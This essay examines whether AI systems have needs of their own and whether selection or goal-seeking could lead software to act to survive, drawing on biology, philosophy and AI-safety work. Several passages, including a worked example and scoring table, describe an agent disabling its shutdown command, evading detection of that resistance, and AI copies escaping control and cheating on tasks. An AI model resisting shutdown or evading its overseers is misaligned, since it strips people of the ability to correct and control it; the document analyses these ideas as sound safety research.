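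Quanta Magazine's sentence is too strong. Developers often train a model on its own replies by scoring them and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, so a model's output during training does change what it becomes. An AI agent with access to the right disk could also delete its own weights. Neither case is much like metabolism. In training, a separate program adjusts the weights to raise scores that the developers chose, and the weights do not decay if training stops. The agent could destroy its weights, but it does not have to maintain them. It would be more careful to say that today's models do not depend on their own output to go on existing.

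The other half of the critique is about goals. Jaeger lists three fundamental differences between organisms and algorithms, and the first is that organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set intrinsic goals, meaning goals that come from their own organisation. An algorithm gets both its target and its computing environment from somebody else. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and a degree of autonomy, but says that these always serve a person or an organisation. Training on huge datasets makes this harder to see, because nobody writes down the goal of each step, yet people still chose the overall task of continuing text. (The other two differences concern the separation of software from hardware, and the messy problems that organisms face.)

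There are two claims here, one about where goals come from and one about what maintains the system. The first is weaker. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler imagine parents who use genetics and upbringing to predispose their child towards music. If the child grows up wanting to be a musician, the wish belongs to the child, although somebody else planned it. Similarly, farmers bred sheepdogs to be useful to them, but a broken leg is still bad for the dog. So a company giving a model its task does not prove that the task could never become the model's own. The claim about maintenance doesn't have this problem, because a sheepdog's body repairs and feeds itself whatever the breeder wanted, and a language model does nothing comparable.

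### Di Paolo's free artifact

Di Paolo leaves open the possibility that a machine could care about surviving. Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need a body to do so, though not a human-shaped one. The body's parts would all have to depend on one another and on exchanges with the surroundings, and nothing could guarantee that any of this would continue. Di Paolo calls such a machine a "free artifact" and says that it is "not inconceivable".

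Di Paolo describes a robot that keeps a skill only by using it. Practising can make the robot overheat, so it also has to manage its temperature and energy supply, and it needs its skills to do that. Such a robot might be able to fold laundry, open doors and find its charger in another room. An afternoon of folding would heat it up and drain its battery, and because it wouldn't be opening any doors, it would also be slowly losing the skill it needs to reach the charger. Since folding laundry would make it harder for the robot to keep itself running, it might reasonably put the job off, and Di Paolo imagines it asking to do it tomorrow instead.

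A free artifact would be poorly suited to working for people. Di Paolo used to ask students at the University of Sussex whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars. Companies that sell AI systems have little commercial reason to build a free artifact, because they want their systems to work around the clock on whatever the customer asks.

The robot has to meet an easier standard than a cell does. Its motors come from a factory, and it can't grow a new one if one burns out. Di Paolo seems to require mutual dependence and a real risk of failure, but not that the robot literally make its own parts. Jaeger is stricter, and expects that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, it will come out of a biology laboratory.

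Much also depends on why the robot's skills fade. A programmer could make them fade by adding a line of code that lowers a number called `skill` every hour, as the virtual pet's program raised `hunger` with every entry. Deleting that line would stop the fading without harming the robot. If the skills fade because they consist in the condition of a material that loses its shape, as a muscle weakens in a plaster cast, there is no such line to delete. Only a robot of this second kind has the precariousness Jonas had in mind.

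Quanta Magazine takes the free artifact as an answer to Hinton, who thinks that a capable AI will work out that it has to survive to finish its tasks. On the enactive view, self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a step towards something else. This is a sound point about what it takes to care about surviving, but a machine without such care might still resist being switched off in order to finish its task.

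Continued existence is not quite a universal goal among organisms. Salmon exhaust themselves spawning and then die. Jaeger calls continued existence the primary goal of any organism but mentions self-sacrifice as an exception, and explains most cases of it by the benefit to offspring and other relatives.

### Cars, knives and laptops

Someone might object that a bacterium's needs are conditional too, since it needs sugar to stay alive just as a car needs oil to run. The critics answer that the two needs serve different ends. The car needs oil so that it can take its owner to work, and the explanation ends with the owner. The bacterium needs sugar to keep its metabolism going, which maintains the membrane that the metabolism depends on, so the explanation leads back to the bacterium. Software is like the car, since the server needs its 140 gigabytes so that a customer gets an answer. It doesn't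 follow that the software is worse off without them.

Basl and Sandler developed a more serious objection in the 2010s, while writing about synthetic organisms such as bacteria with engineered genomes. A flower makes nectar because nectar attracted pollinators to its ancestors, which then left more offspring. In that sense the nectar has a purpose, as do the plant's other parts. Basl and Sandler hold that a thing whose parts have a purpose is directed towards goals, and that whatever helps it towards those goals is good for it. This explains how acid rain can be bad for a maple that feels nothing. But a car's wheels are also there because of what they do, although engineers chose them, whereas natural selection favoured the nectar. By the same reasoning, rust is bad for the car, and would be even if every human being had died.

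Basl and Sandler look for a difference that would explain why a maple has a good of its own and a car doesn't, and find none that works. Saying that the maple is alive only restates the distinction. Organisms respond to change and protect themselves, but so does a laptop, which speeds up its fan when it gets hot and quarantines infected files. Requiring a natural origin would exclude engineered bacteria. Basl and Sandler therefore accept that cars and laptops have a good of their own, but deny that this obliges anyone to take account of it.

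Most philosophers who consider this conclusion take it as proof that the argument is flawed. Moosavi gives the example of a chef's knife. People say that washing it by hand is good for it, but they normally mean that doing so helps the knife function well. Basl later turned the argument into a dilemma, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Death of the Ethic of Life* sets out. Those who think that every living thing matters morally must either give up their best explanation of how a plant can have interests or extend moral standing to artefacts. Basl used the dilemma to challenge claims about the moral standing of plants, not to argue that laptops have moral standing.

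Someone who starts from the cell can argue that interests depend on whether a system's parts maintain it now, rather than on a history of selection. A knife fails this test, because its edge helps it to cut but cutting blunts the edge. A laptop's fan is a harder case. The processor controls the fan and the fan keeps the processor from overheating, which makes a small loop of self-maintenance. But neither part makes the other, and both will last for years with the laptop switched off.

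Moosavi reports that Holm and Hoffmann have each explored this way of separating organisms from artefacts. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, defended the appeal to selection history against Holm, and Moosavi thinks neither version succeeds. Both have awkward results. If self-maintenance is enough for having interests, flames and hurricanes may have them. If a history of selection is required, a flower that formed by chance would have no interests, even if it matched a real flower molecule for molecule. Acid would wither both flowers in the same way but would be bad only for the real one. Basl and Sandler accept this, but it seems harder to believe than anything the other side says about flames, since defenders of the cell account can at least reply that a flame produces very little of itself.

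Basl and Sandler show that critics of AI language can't rely on the fact that organisms have parts with functions, because nearly every artefact has those too. This gives little support to the view that chatbots want to survive, because if the argument works, a chatbot has a good of its own in the same sense as a wheelbarrow does.

### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio agree with most of the critique and use it to guide the design of machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they object that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" They propose giving a machine its own overriding goal of self-preservation, based on homeostasis. Homeostasis is the regulation by which a body keeps its temperature, chemistry and other conditions within the range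 that supports life.

Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that present robots have no use for a goal of survival, because their owners keep them wired, powered and comfortable. Man and Damasio would build robots from soft materials full of sensors. A cut in the skin could then threaten what lies beneath, and the robot would have to detect and repair the damage. They expect such a robot to find its own solutions to dangers that no programmer foresaw. They also expect it to have something equivalent to feelings, and suggest making it safe by giving it empathy.

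Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a version of the idea in software. They trained a small neural network to recognise images of handwritten digits, and let the digits affect its learning rate, which is how much it changes its weights after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, for instance every hundred images, the program calculated a new rate from the network's reading of the current digit. It then tested a simulated copy of the network on recent images at both rates, and adopted the new rate only if the copy did better with it. To make the task harder, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every 0 might start to count as a 9.

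When the labels did not change, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate. With up to about ten swaps per pass through the data, the self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every hundred images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. Man and colleagues did not compare the self-regulating network with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show that homeostasis is an especially good way to adjust it.

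It also does not show that the network had a need of its own. Man and colleagues criticise earlier systems for regulating arbitrary numbers that somebody had labelled "homeostatic", and the criticism still partly applies to their own system. There is a real feedback loop, because the learning rate affects how well the network copes with later images. But a programmer decided which digits would raise that rate. In their published pseudocode, the effect depends on the network's classification of the digit, even when the classification is wrong, so misreading a digit does not harm the network the way misidentifying a berry harms a bird. If the learning rate fell to zero, the network would stop learning but otherwise stay the same. The pseudocode also contains a variable called `ingest_accuracy`, the kind of suggestive name that McDermott criticised.

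*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), whose ten authors include Damasio, defines three terms that make it easier to say what is lacking. An agent is *sensitive* to something in its environment if that thing can change how the agent senses, decides or acts. It is *mortal* if it can enter a state in which it can no longer do anything and from which no outside reset can bring it back. It is *vulnerable* to the extent that its sensitivity threatens its ability to stay out of such states. According to the paper, simulated agents are usually only partly sensitive, because the simulated world can change what they have learned but not their basic design. This is true of the digit network, since no digit could damage its two inner layers of 80 and 60 units.

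Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that vulnerable machines will come to care about others. An agent that has to keep its options open over a long period in an uncertain world will often do better with capable partners, so it has a reason to protect them. They admit that an agent might instead gain options by taking them from others, but argue that this tends to backfire in the long run. So far they have offered an argument and a proposed framework but no experiments, and vulnerable animals have often preyed on others.

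*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) extends the programme to feeling. It starts from the observation that an organism has several needs that it can't trade against each other. Plenty of water does not make up for a lack of warmth, so the organism has to put one need first. On this view, the organism feels a need when uncertainty about meeting it gives that need priority, which is why people notice their breathing mainly when it becomes difficult. An artificial agent that ranked its needs in this way would have feelings by this definition, but readers who think a feeling is more than its role in setting priorities will not accept the definition.

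The critics mostly respond to these projects by asking for more work of the same kind. Di Paolo's free artifact closely resembles Man and Damasio's soft robot, and Man and Damasio cite Di Paolo, Jonas, and Maturana and Varela. Jaeger, the exception, denies that anything run by an algorithm could be an agent, even inside a robot. Hossaini fears that machines able to fuel and reproduce themselves could spread like an invasive species, and proposes engineering standards that would forbid machines from drawing energy directly from their environment.

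### Levin's objection to the categories

The biologist Michael Levin would say that the discussion so far has relied on a bad question. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he argues that people who call something a "machine" or an "organism" are proposing a set of tools for dealing with it, and that the two categories aren't mutually exclusive. Treating a patient's body as a mechanism works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but badly for a psychotherapist. It helps a heating engineer to think of a thermostat as having a tiny goal, because the engineer can then change the temperature setting without rewiring anything. On this view, people have to find out by experiment which tools work on a given system.

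Levin uses mixed cases to argue against a sharp division between living things and machines. A body made half of human cells and half of engineered circuits does not clearly belong on either side, and neither would a shiny metallic visitor from another planet who was good company and might have been designed. Levin also complains that people who insist that living things are not machines rarely say which machines they mean. Levin claims a place in the biological tradition alongside Maturana and Varela, but objects that its members see how living things exceed our models of them yet assume that our models capture everything about machines.

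Defenders of the cell account can agree about the surgeon and the psychotherapist, because their point is about what happens when a system's activity stops, not about which tools people find useful. A cell that stops metabolising falls apart even if a biologist calls it a machine, and a switched-off laptop stays in one piece even if its owner talks to it. But defenders should give up the sharp line. The body that is half cells and half circuits need not be a puzzle, because one can ask how much of its own upkeep it does and accept "some of it" as an answer. Levin's complaint about vagueness does not apply to Jaeger, who specifies machines equivalent to Turing's general model of a computer.

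The two sides disagree less about present technology than Levin's title suggests. Levin says that some opponents, when pressed, retreat to the claim that the machines built so far are nothing like life, and adds, "And with this, I largely agree". But Levin expects that claim not to hold for long, and sees no reason why engineers could not build living organisation into other materials.

### Present software and future machines

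The biological account gives good reason to think that present software has no needs of its own. Whether it also means that software could never have them depends on what "software" refers to. A program, meaning written instructions or a file of weights, doesn't have to do anything to last. The same would be true of a larger or cleverer program, and Jaeger is right that having needs depends on organisation rather than size.

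A physical machine controlled by a program, however, might have needs. Nothing in the account of the cell shows that only carbon chemistry can be organised in this way, and Di Paolo's robot gives an idea of what to look for. The need would belong to the robot and not to its program, much as hunger belongs to an animal and not to a diagram of its nerves, so copying the program onto a laptop would not copy the robot's need to reach the charger.

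Jaeger needs further premises to conclude that no algorithm could ever have such needs. Jaeger accepts that programs, including those that rewrite their own rules, can imitate self-production, but denies that the imitation would be alive. This is plausible for an ordinary simulation of a cell, which represents starvation without starving. When the simulated membrane bursts, the computer keeps running as before. But Jaeger's denial also covers robots, where it relies on the claim that computers keep software and hardware separate and on disputed arguments about symbols.

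Engineers don't have to keep software and hardware separate. Hinton has proposed "mortal computation", in which a network learns to exploit the quirks of one particular piece of hardware. Its weights would be useless on any other chip, so its knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. "Survive" is a poor word for today's chatbots because they can easily be copied and restored, which this network could not be. That would not by itself give the chip a need, because a chip can be irreplaceable and still do nothing to keep itself working.

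## Whether selection or goal-seeking could make software act to survive

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer across a network. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) reports that it infected some 6,000 machines within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm usually checked whether a copy was already running on a machine, and shut down if it found one. Morris expected administrators to keep the worm out by making their machines pretend a copy was already running, so he programmed it to stay anyway about one time in seven.

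Software without a metabolism can therefore do things that keep it running, at least if a programmer writes the code for them. Some researchers expect AI systems to do so even without such code, and they have two main arguments. The argument from selection is that programs that happen to last or spread will come to outnumber the rest. The argument from goal-seeking is that staying in operation will help a system achieve almost any goal. Neither argument depends on the software being alive or on its existence mattering to it, so showing that software lacks a cell's intrinsic goals does not refute them.

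### Selection among programs

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ from each other (variation), they pass their characteristics on to later generations (heredity), and the variants spread at different rates (differential reproduction). None of these conditions involves cells or chemistry. Morris's worm had heredity and spread very fast, but its copies were all the same, so no variant could displace another.

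In January 1990 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, ran Tierra, a program designed to meet all three conditions. He described it in the paper *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Tierra simulated a simple computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one self-copying program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long. The ancestor measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory of that size, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, and started the copy running as a separate program. Tierra gave each program a short turn on the processor. Ray also designed Tierra to make occasional errors, such as flipping a bit in memory or miscopying an instruction.

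As the memory filled up, a routine Ray named the reaper removed programs to make room. New programs joined the bottom of a queue and the reaper removed programs from the top, so the oldest were generally removed first. A program that made errors moved up the queue, and one that successfully carried out certain difficult instructions could move down a little and last longer.

Ray had written only the ancestor and the rules, but before long programs of 45 instructions appeared that had lost the code for copying. Any program could read and execute another's instructions, though not overwrite them, so these programs reproduced by running a longer neighbour's copying code. Ray called them parasites. They could not reproduce without a host nearby, so they became rarer whenever they crowded out their hosts. Some hosts of 79 instructions were immune to them. Other programs took over a parasite's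 turns on the processor when it began to run their copying code, and used those turns to copy themselves. Later still, programs of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only when surrounded by similar programs, as did cheats of 27 instructions that exploited this arrangement.

Tierra shows that selection can give software protective features that nobody planned. Immunity kept some hosts' lineages going in a memory full of parasites. But no program evolved a way to disable the reaper, because none of the programs' instructions could alter the reaper's code. Selection can only produce resistance to shutdown if some variants are harder to shut down than others and pass that trait on.

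### Whether anything in Tierra ate or died

Ray compared processor time to energy and memory to living space. The comparison helps in following which programs competed with each other, but programs in Tierra did not need processor time the way organisms need food. A program that missed its turn stayed as it was, and the computer drew about the same electricity whichever programs it was running. The reaper killed a program by taking it off the list of those due a turn and marking its block of memory as free. The instructions stayed in place until another program wrote over them, and until then a neighbouring program could still run them.

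In *Simulations, Realizations, and Theories of Life* (1989), the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished a simulation, which represents a process in symbols, from a realisation, which is a material instance of it. A flight simulator, for example, can represent every gust of wind without leaving the ground. Pattee argued that adding detail to a simulation of life would only make it a better simulation, not make it alive.

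By this test, Tierra's programs really copied themselves but did not really feed. When a program copied itself, a second pattern of instructions appeared in the machine's memory and did whatever the first one did. The copy was itself a program, not a representation of one. Tierra therefore realised natural selection, with variation, heredity and differential reproduction. It did not realise metabolism and hardly even simulated it, since the programs represented no chemistry and "energy" was only Ray's name for processor time.

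In *Learning from Functionalism* (1992), the philosopher Elliott Sober examined strong artificial life, the claim that a suitable program would be alive and not just a model of something alive. Supporters had borrowed the idea from functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Sober agreed that many biological properties do not depend on a particular material, but that does not mean a computer can have all of them by running a program. A computer can simulate digestion without digesting anything, although a steel machine might digest if it broke down food and used the energy.

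Ray counted a system as living if it could copy itself and keep evolving without a fixed limit. Someone who thinks life requires metabolism would say Tierra contained no life. They could still agree on every event in the computer's memory, including the spread of immunity, so the argument from selection does not depend on who is right.

### Hendrycks on the AI market

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread their own influence with little regard for people. Selfishness in this sense does not require feelings.

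Hendrycks illustrates the argument with an invented story about companies that give similar agents different rules. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it tends to make more money, and other companies copy it. Companies also stop checking their agents' decisions, because checking is slow and months pass without a decision needing correction. The weaker rules spread without anyone intending it. Since a programmer or another AI can change software quickly, many generations of software could pass in the time a biologist would need to observe one generation of organisms.

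Hendrycks says that many agents will develop self-preservation "since their ability to achieve their goals depends on continuing to function." This explanation relies on goal-seeking, so the arguments from selection and goal-seeking are less independent than they look. Selection alone could still make some software hard to remove. Hendrycks mentions agents that embed themselves in power grids or financial systems, and agents that appeal to human compassion. Either kind would be hard to remove, whether or not it had planned to be. Something like the second case happened in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and restored it to paying customers within days because they complained. Many people had grown attached to the model's warm manner, which helped keep it in service even though GPT-4o took no step to save itself.

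### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) summarises a reply that the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote for the journal *Philosophical Studies*. They agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, since models differ, one version leads to the next, and unsuccessful ones drop out of the market. But dogs bred by humans meet the same conditions, and most dogs are friendly, because when dogs attack humans, people put them down or stop them from breeding. According to Boudry, only blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing, tends to produce selfishness.

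Boudry considers an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI models clearly meet this criterion at present, because companies decide which ones to train, release and retire. If a chatbot encourages suicide, its developer hurries to change it. People may control AI models even more tightly than they control dogs. OpenAI trained GPT-3's weights from scratch, so what GPT-3 inherited from GPT-2 (mainly designs, data and experience) went through engineers who could drop anything they disliked.

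Hendrycks expects competition to weaken this control. Boudry answers that ruthless companies can sell gentle products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Boudry adds that a hostile state might want a robot that kills its enemies, but not one that turns on its makers.

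These examples work best where the buyer suffers from the product's faults and can see them. A crash is hard to hide, and the passengers are the customers. In Hendrycks's story, the company benefits from its agent's law-breaking and other people bear the harm. Boudry says that pit bulls show how far domestication depends on what the breeder wants, which supports Hendrycks's argument here.

Breeders also have to notice a trait before they can select against it. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which Darwin contrasted with nature's ability to act on every internal organ. Developers are in a similar position, because they can reward a model for how it behaves in training and testing, and a model that behaves well there but differently elsewhere would pass. Domestication would therefore not reliably remove such models, though this does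 not show that they are common.

Boudry admits that breeding has never fully erased the wish to live, since cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. But cattle, unlike AI models, had wild ancestors shaped by blind selection. That difference is real, although language models learn from text written by people, who did have such ancestors and have written a great deal about not wanting to die. In a later essay for Human Progress, Boudry accepts that models can learn to lie and manipulate from this text, and calls that a reason not to give them unrestricted access to anybody's email or bank account.

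Boudry and Hendrycks nearly agree about what would happen if people lost control of copying. Boudry borrows an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Boudry thinks this could well breed machines that resist being unplugged. In the Human Progress essay, he says the likelier danger is that AI systems go feral, escaping their developers and replicating on their own, and he thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned. Selection among escaped copies would be blind in the relevant sense. Administrators would delete the copies they found, and the ones that were hard to find would survive to make more.

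### Survival as a means to something else

The second argument does not depend on reproduction. Its best-known early version is in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Suppose a system has a goal, can predict the results of its actions, and picks the action that best serves the goal. It cannot work on the goal while it is off. For most goals, then, plans in which somebody turns the system off will score badly, and it will choose plans in which it stays on. Survival is an instrumental goal for such a system, meaning that the system pursues it only because it helps achieve another goal.

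Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of the risk to others, because doing so would serve its goal of playing chess. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

The idea is usually called instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to similar strategies. Its most quoted line, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," comes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The entry *instrumental convergence*, written by supporters of the idea, gives the example of finding a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that somebody had built it for a purpose without knowing which one, because such cables would be useful for many purposes.

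Hinton told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive to do what people asked, and so will adopt the goal of surviving "even if it is never externally given" that goal. This claim is stronger than Omohundro's, because Omohundro allowed that designers might counteract a drive, while Hinton said that any such agent "will derive this goal."

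### A worked example

An agent has ten tasks and scores 1 point for each. There is a 0.4 chance that its operator will switch it off before it starts. The agent could prevent this, perhaps by disabling the command that stops it, but doing so would use up the time for one task.

If the agent accepts the risk, it has a 0.6 chance of scoring 10 and a 0.4 chance of scoring nothing:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

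If an agent prevents the switch-off, it completes nine tasks for certain and scores 9. An agent that picks the option with the higher score will disable the switch-off command. The calculation doesn't involve fear of death, and an ordinary planning program could do it.

Now suppose that stopping on request earns full credit, as though the agent had finished everything. Accepting the risk then scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, and preventing the switch-off still scores 9. The agent is as intelligent as before and plans in the same way, but it no longer blocks the switch-off. Other changes to the objective have the same effect.

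| How the agent scores | Accepts the risk | Prevents the switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each task it completes | 6 | 9 |
| The same, with full credit for stopping on request | 10 | 9 |
| 1 point for each task that it or an equally good replacement completes | 10 | 9 |
| 1 point for each task it completes, minus 4 for defying the operator | 6 | 5 |

The third row matters because people can easily copy software. If the agent's goal is for the tasks to get done, and the operator plans to start a newer model on them straight away, shutting the agent down does not hinder that goal. The agent has a reason to protect its own process only if its goal refers to that process, or if the replacement would do the work worse or do different work.

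The length of the job matters too. With one point per completed task and *n* tasks, accepting the risk scores 0.6*n* and preventing the switch-off scores *n* − 1. Prevention scores higher only when 0.4*n* is greater than 1, which means three tasks or more. With a single task, the agent would spend all its time on prevention and score 0, compared with 0.6 for accepting the risk.

So Hinton is wrong to say "any", at least for agents that choose by a score of this kind. Whether such an agent protects itself depends on its objective as well as its intelligence. The argument then depends on how common the objectives that lead to self-protection are, and how hard it is to give a system a different one.

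### How common the troublesome objectives are

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to answer the first part mathematically in 2021. A simplified example illustrates their result. A robot can end up switched off or in any of three rooms, and each of the four outcomes is given a random score. Being off gets the highest score one time in four, so the best plan avoids being switched off three times in four. With 99 rooms, the best plan avoids it 99 times in a hundred. Staying on keeps many outcomes available, and a random goal is more likely to be best met by one of them than by the single outcome of being off.

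Developers do not choose objectives at random, however. They could give the off state a high score, and then the number of rooms would make no difference. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that neither this theorem nor the informal arguments show that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Explaining one disabled command requires a much weaker claim, since an agent could prevent a single shutdown and finish its ten tasks without seeking more power.

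Giving an agent full credit for being stopped can give it a reason to provoke the operator into stopping it. An agent that expects to finish only eight of its ten tasks would score 10 if stopped and 8 if left alone. Setting the credit equal to the score the agent could expect if left alone removes this incentive. The agent then scores 8 whether or not the operator stops it, and 7 if it spends one task's worth of time preventing a stop. Nate Soares and colleagues examined designs of this type in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found further gaps. For example, an agent that is indifferent between running and stopping has no reason to keep its off switch working.

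In the Human Progress essay, Boudry suggests a blunter rule: any resistance to shutdown sets the agent's reward to zero. In the worked example, preventing shutdown would then score 0 instead of 9. But the rule only works if somebody notices the resistance. If operators detect it with probability *q*, preventing shutdown scores 9 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 6 whenever *q* is below one third.

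A deeper difficulty is that developers train modern systems instead of writing in the objective, so a system may learn a different objective from the one they intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and in new levels with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Similarly, a developer might give an agent full credit for stopping throughout training and still end up with one that values finishing its task. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the firmest defenders of instrumental convergence, rely heavily on this possibility. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) hold that AI far beyond human ability is very likely to pursue goals, and very likely to pursue the wrong ones.

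Thorstad replies that the agent with the keys was a very simple system, and that a language model has a far better grasp of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said no and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands the instruction, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do after training on thousands of tasks that reward finishing, because a system can describe the right choice and make a different one.

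### Whether useful means get pursued

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the argument gets intelligence wrong. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to bring a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. Mitchell also cited the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says that only large corporations really pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences, and that people have modelled their fears about AI on them.

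Thorstad's paper helps explain what the coffee example does and does not refute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of instrumental convergence infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things from the claim that those things would help with a wide range of goals. This does not follow. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, the agent in the last row of the table gives enough weight to obeying its operator that it leaves the command alone, although disabling the command would get more tasks done.

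Mitchell's example is more convincing against the idea that an agent would take over the world to make coffee than against the idea that it would take easy precautions. The person fetching the coffee looks before crossing the road, and would probably step around somebody who blocked the door. If an agent can disable a command in a few seconds and nothing in its objective counts against doing so, a modest degree of goal-seeking is enough to make it disable the command.

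Katja Grace's essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives defenders another reply to Mitchell. Suppose a system has inconsistent preferences: it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader could keep offering it the drink it prefers to the one it has, and collect a penny each time. Grace argues that the system, its designers and its competitors all put pressure on it to become more consistent, so AI may grow more goal-directed even if it does not start that way. This is a good reason not to rely on AI staying as inconsistent as present systems are. But consistency does not determine what a system's goals are, and a system can consistently prefer to stop when told.

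### Short goals and endless possibilities

Boudry mainly objects that people imagine AI goals as being like their own, which last a lifetime and apply everywhere. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense, and no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate. Boudry says developers should likewise give AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and that remain subject to further instructions.

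The chess program is a poor guide to agents because its calculations cover only the board, so it cannot represent a plug or plan to protect one. An agent that reads its company's email and can run commands on a server might find both a plan to replace it and a way to interfere. Boudry's advice about time limits is better, and the worked example supports it, since an agent with one short task gains nothing by protecting itself. But customers also want agents for jobs without an obvious end, such as running a business or making money. Defenders add that an agent need not keep a goal of survival from one session to the next, because it could work out each time that shutdown would interrupt its job.

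In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the philosopher Francis Heylighen objects that planning to remove every obstacle to a goal takes more calculation than anyone could do. He starts from the frame problem, the impossibility of checking every consequence that might matter. A game of chess with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. An agent trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would need to plan for rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and for how each remedy affects the others. Heylighen says that language models avoid this by choosing only the next few steps that seem plausible in context. These steps reflect ordinary human values because the models learned what is plausible from text that people wrote.

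This is a strong argument against an agent that optimises everything, but an agent can disable a command without considering sunspots. Chess programs beat every human player even though they cannot examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ games. An agent that has just read a message about its own shutdown has one obvious obstacle and perhaps one or two ways round it. Resistance can also be plausible behaviour, since people in stories and in history have very often tried to avoid being killed. When a model continues a story about a threatened machine, resistance might be the most plausible next step.

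### Caring and acting

Di Paolo objects to Hinton that a system which really cared about surviving would not treat survival as a subgoal. He is right about the agent in the worked example, which protects itself to gain 3 extra points and would accept shutdown if someone changed the scoring. A hungry animal would still mind starving if it were rewarded for it. The agent does disable the shutdown command, but Hinton overstates his case when he says that chatbots "want to survive like we do".

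A narrower objection concerns another item on Omohundro's list, the drive to keep one's present goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require this. When an agent gives up the goal of making coffee, it is not failing to do what its goal requires, because it no longer has that goal. If this is correct, an agent may have less reason to resist reprogramming than Omohundro thought. The argument does not help much with shutdown, since an agent that lets its operator switch it off still has its goal when it does so.

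### Whether the idea is incoherent

In an October 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that people have defined instrumental convergence so vaguely that it may have made no real predictions, and that the definition probably cannot be repaired. Arepo considers it a poor model of how AI behaves even on the most charitable reading. Arepo also groups it with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had any evidence, few of which came true, and wants a better-grounded framework to replace it. Arepo describes the post as a work in progress by a non-expert.

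The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Thorstad shows that several writers define instrumental convergence as a claim about what would be useful, then use it as a claim about what agents will do. Stating the two claims separately would fix this. The argument is more fairly called incomplete than incoherent, because it gives a definite answer once we specify the objective, the probability of shutdown and what the agent would give up to avoid it, and that answer changes with the objective.

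The complaint about prediction is harder to answer. Defenders can say the argument was always about very capable agents with long-term goals, so the behaviour of weaker systems is not a fair test. This position is consistent, but it means that little that happens now could count against it. In practice, defenders do cite present systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) look back on a year in which swarms of OpenAI's agents broke out onto the internet, and say the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, "acquire resources and internet access" and investigate "their own mortality". Arepo criticises this use of instrumental convergence to explain the attack on Hugging Face.

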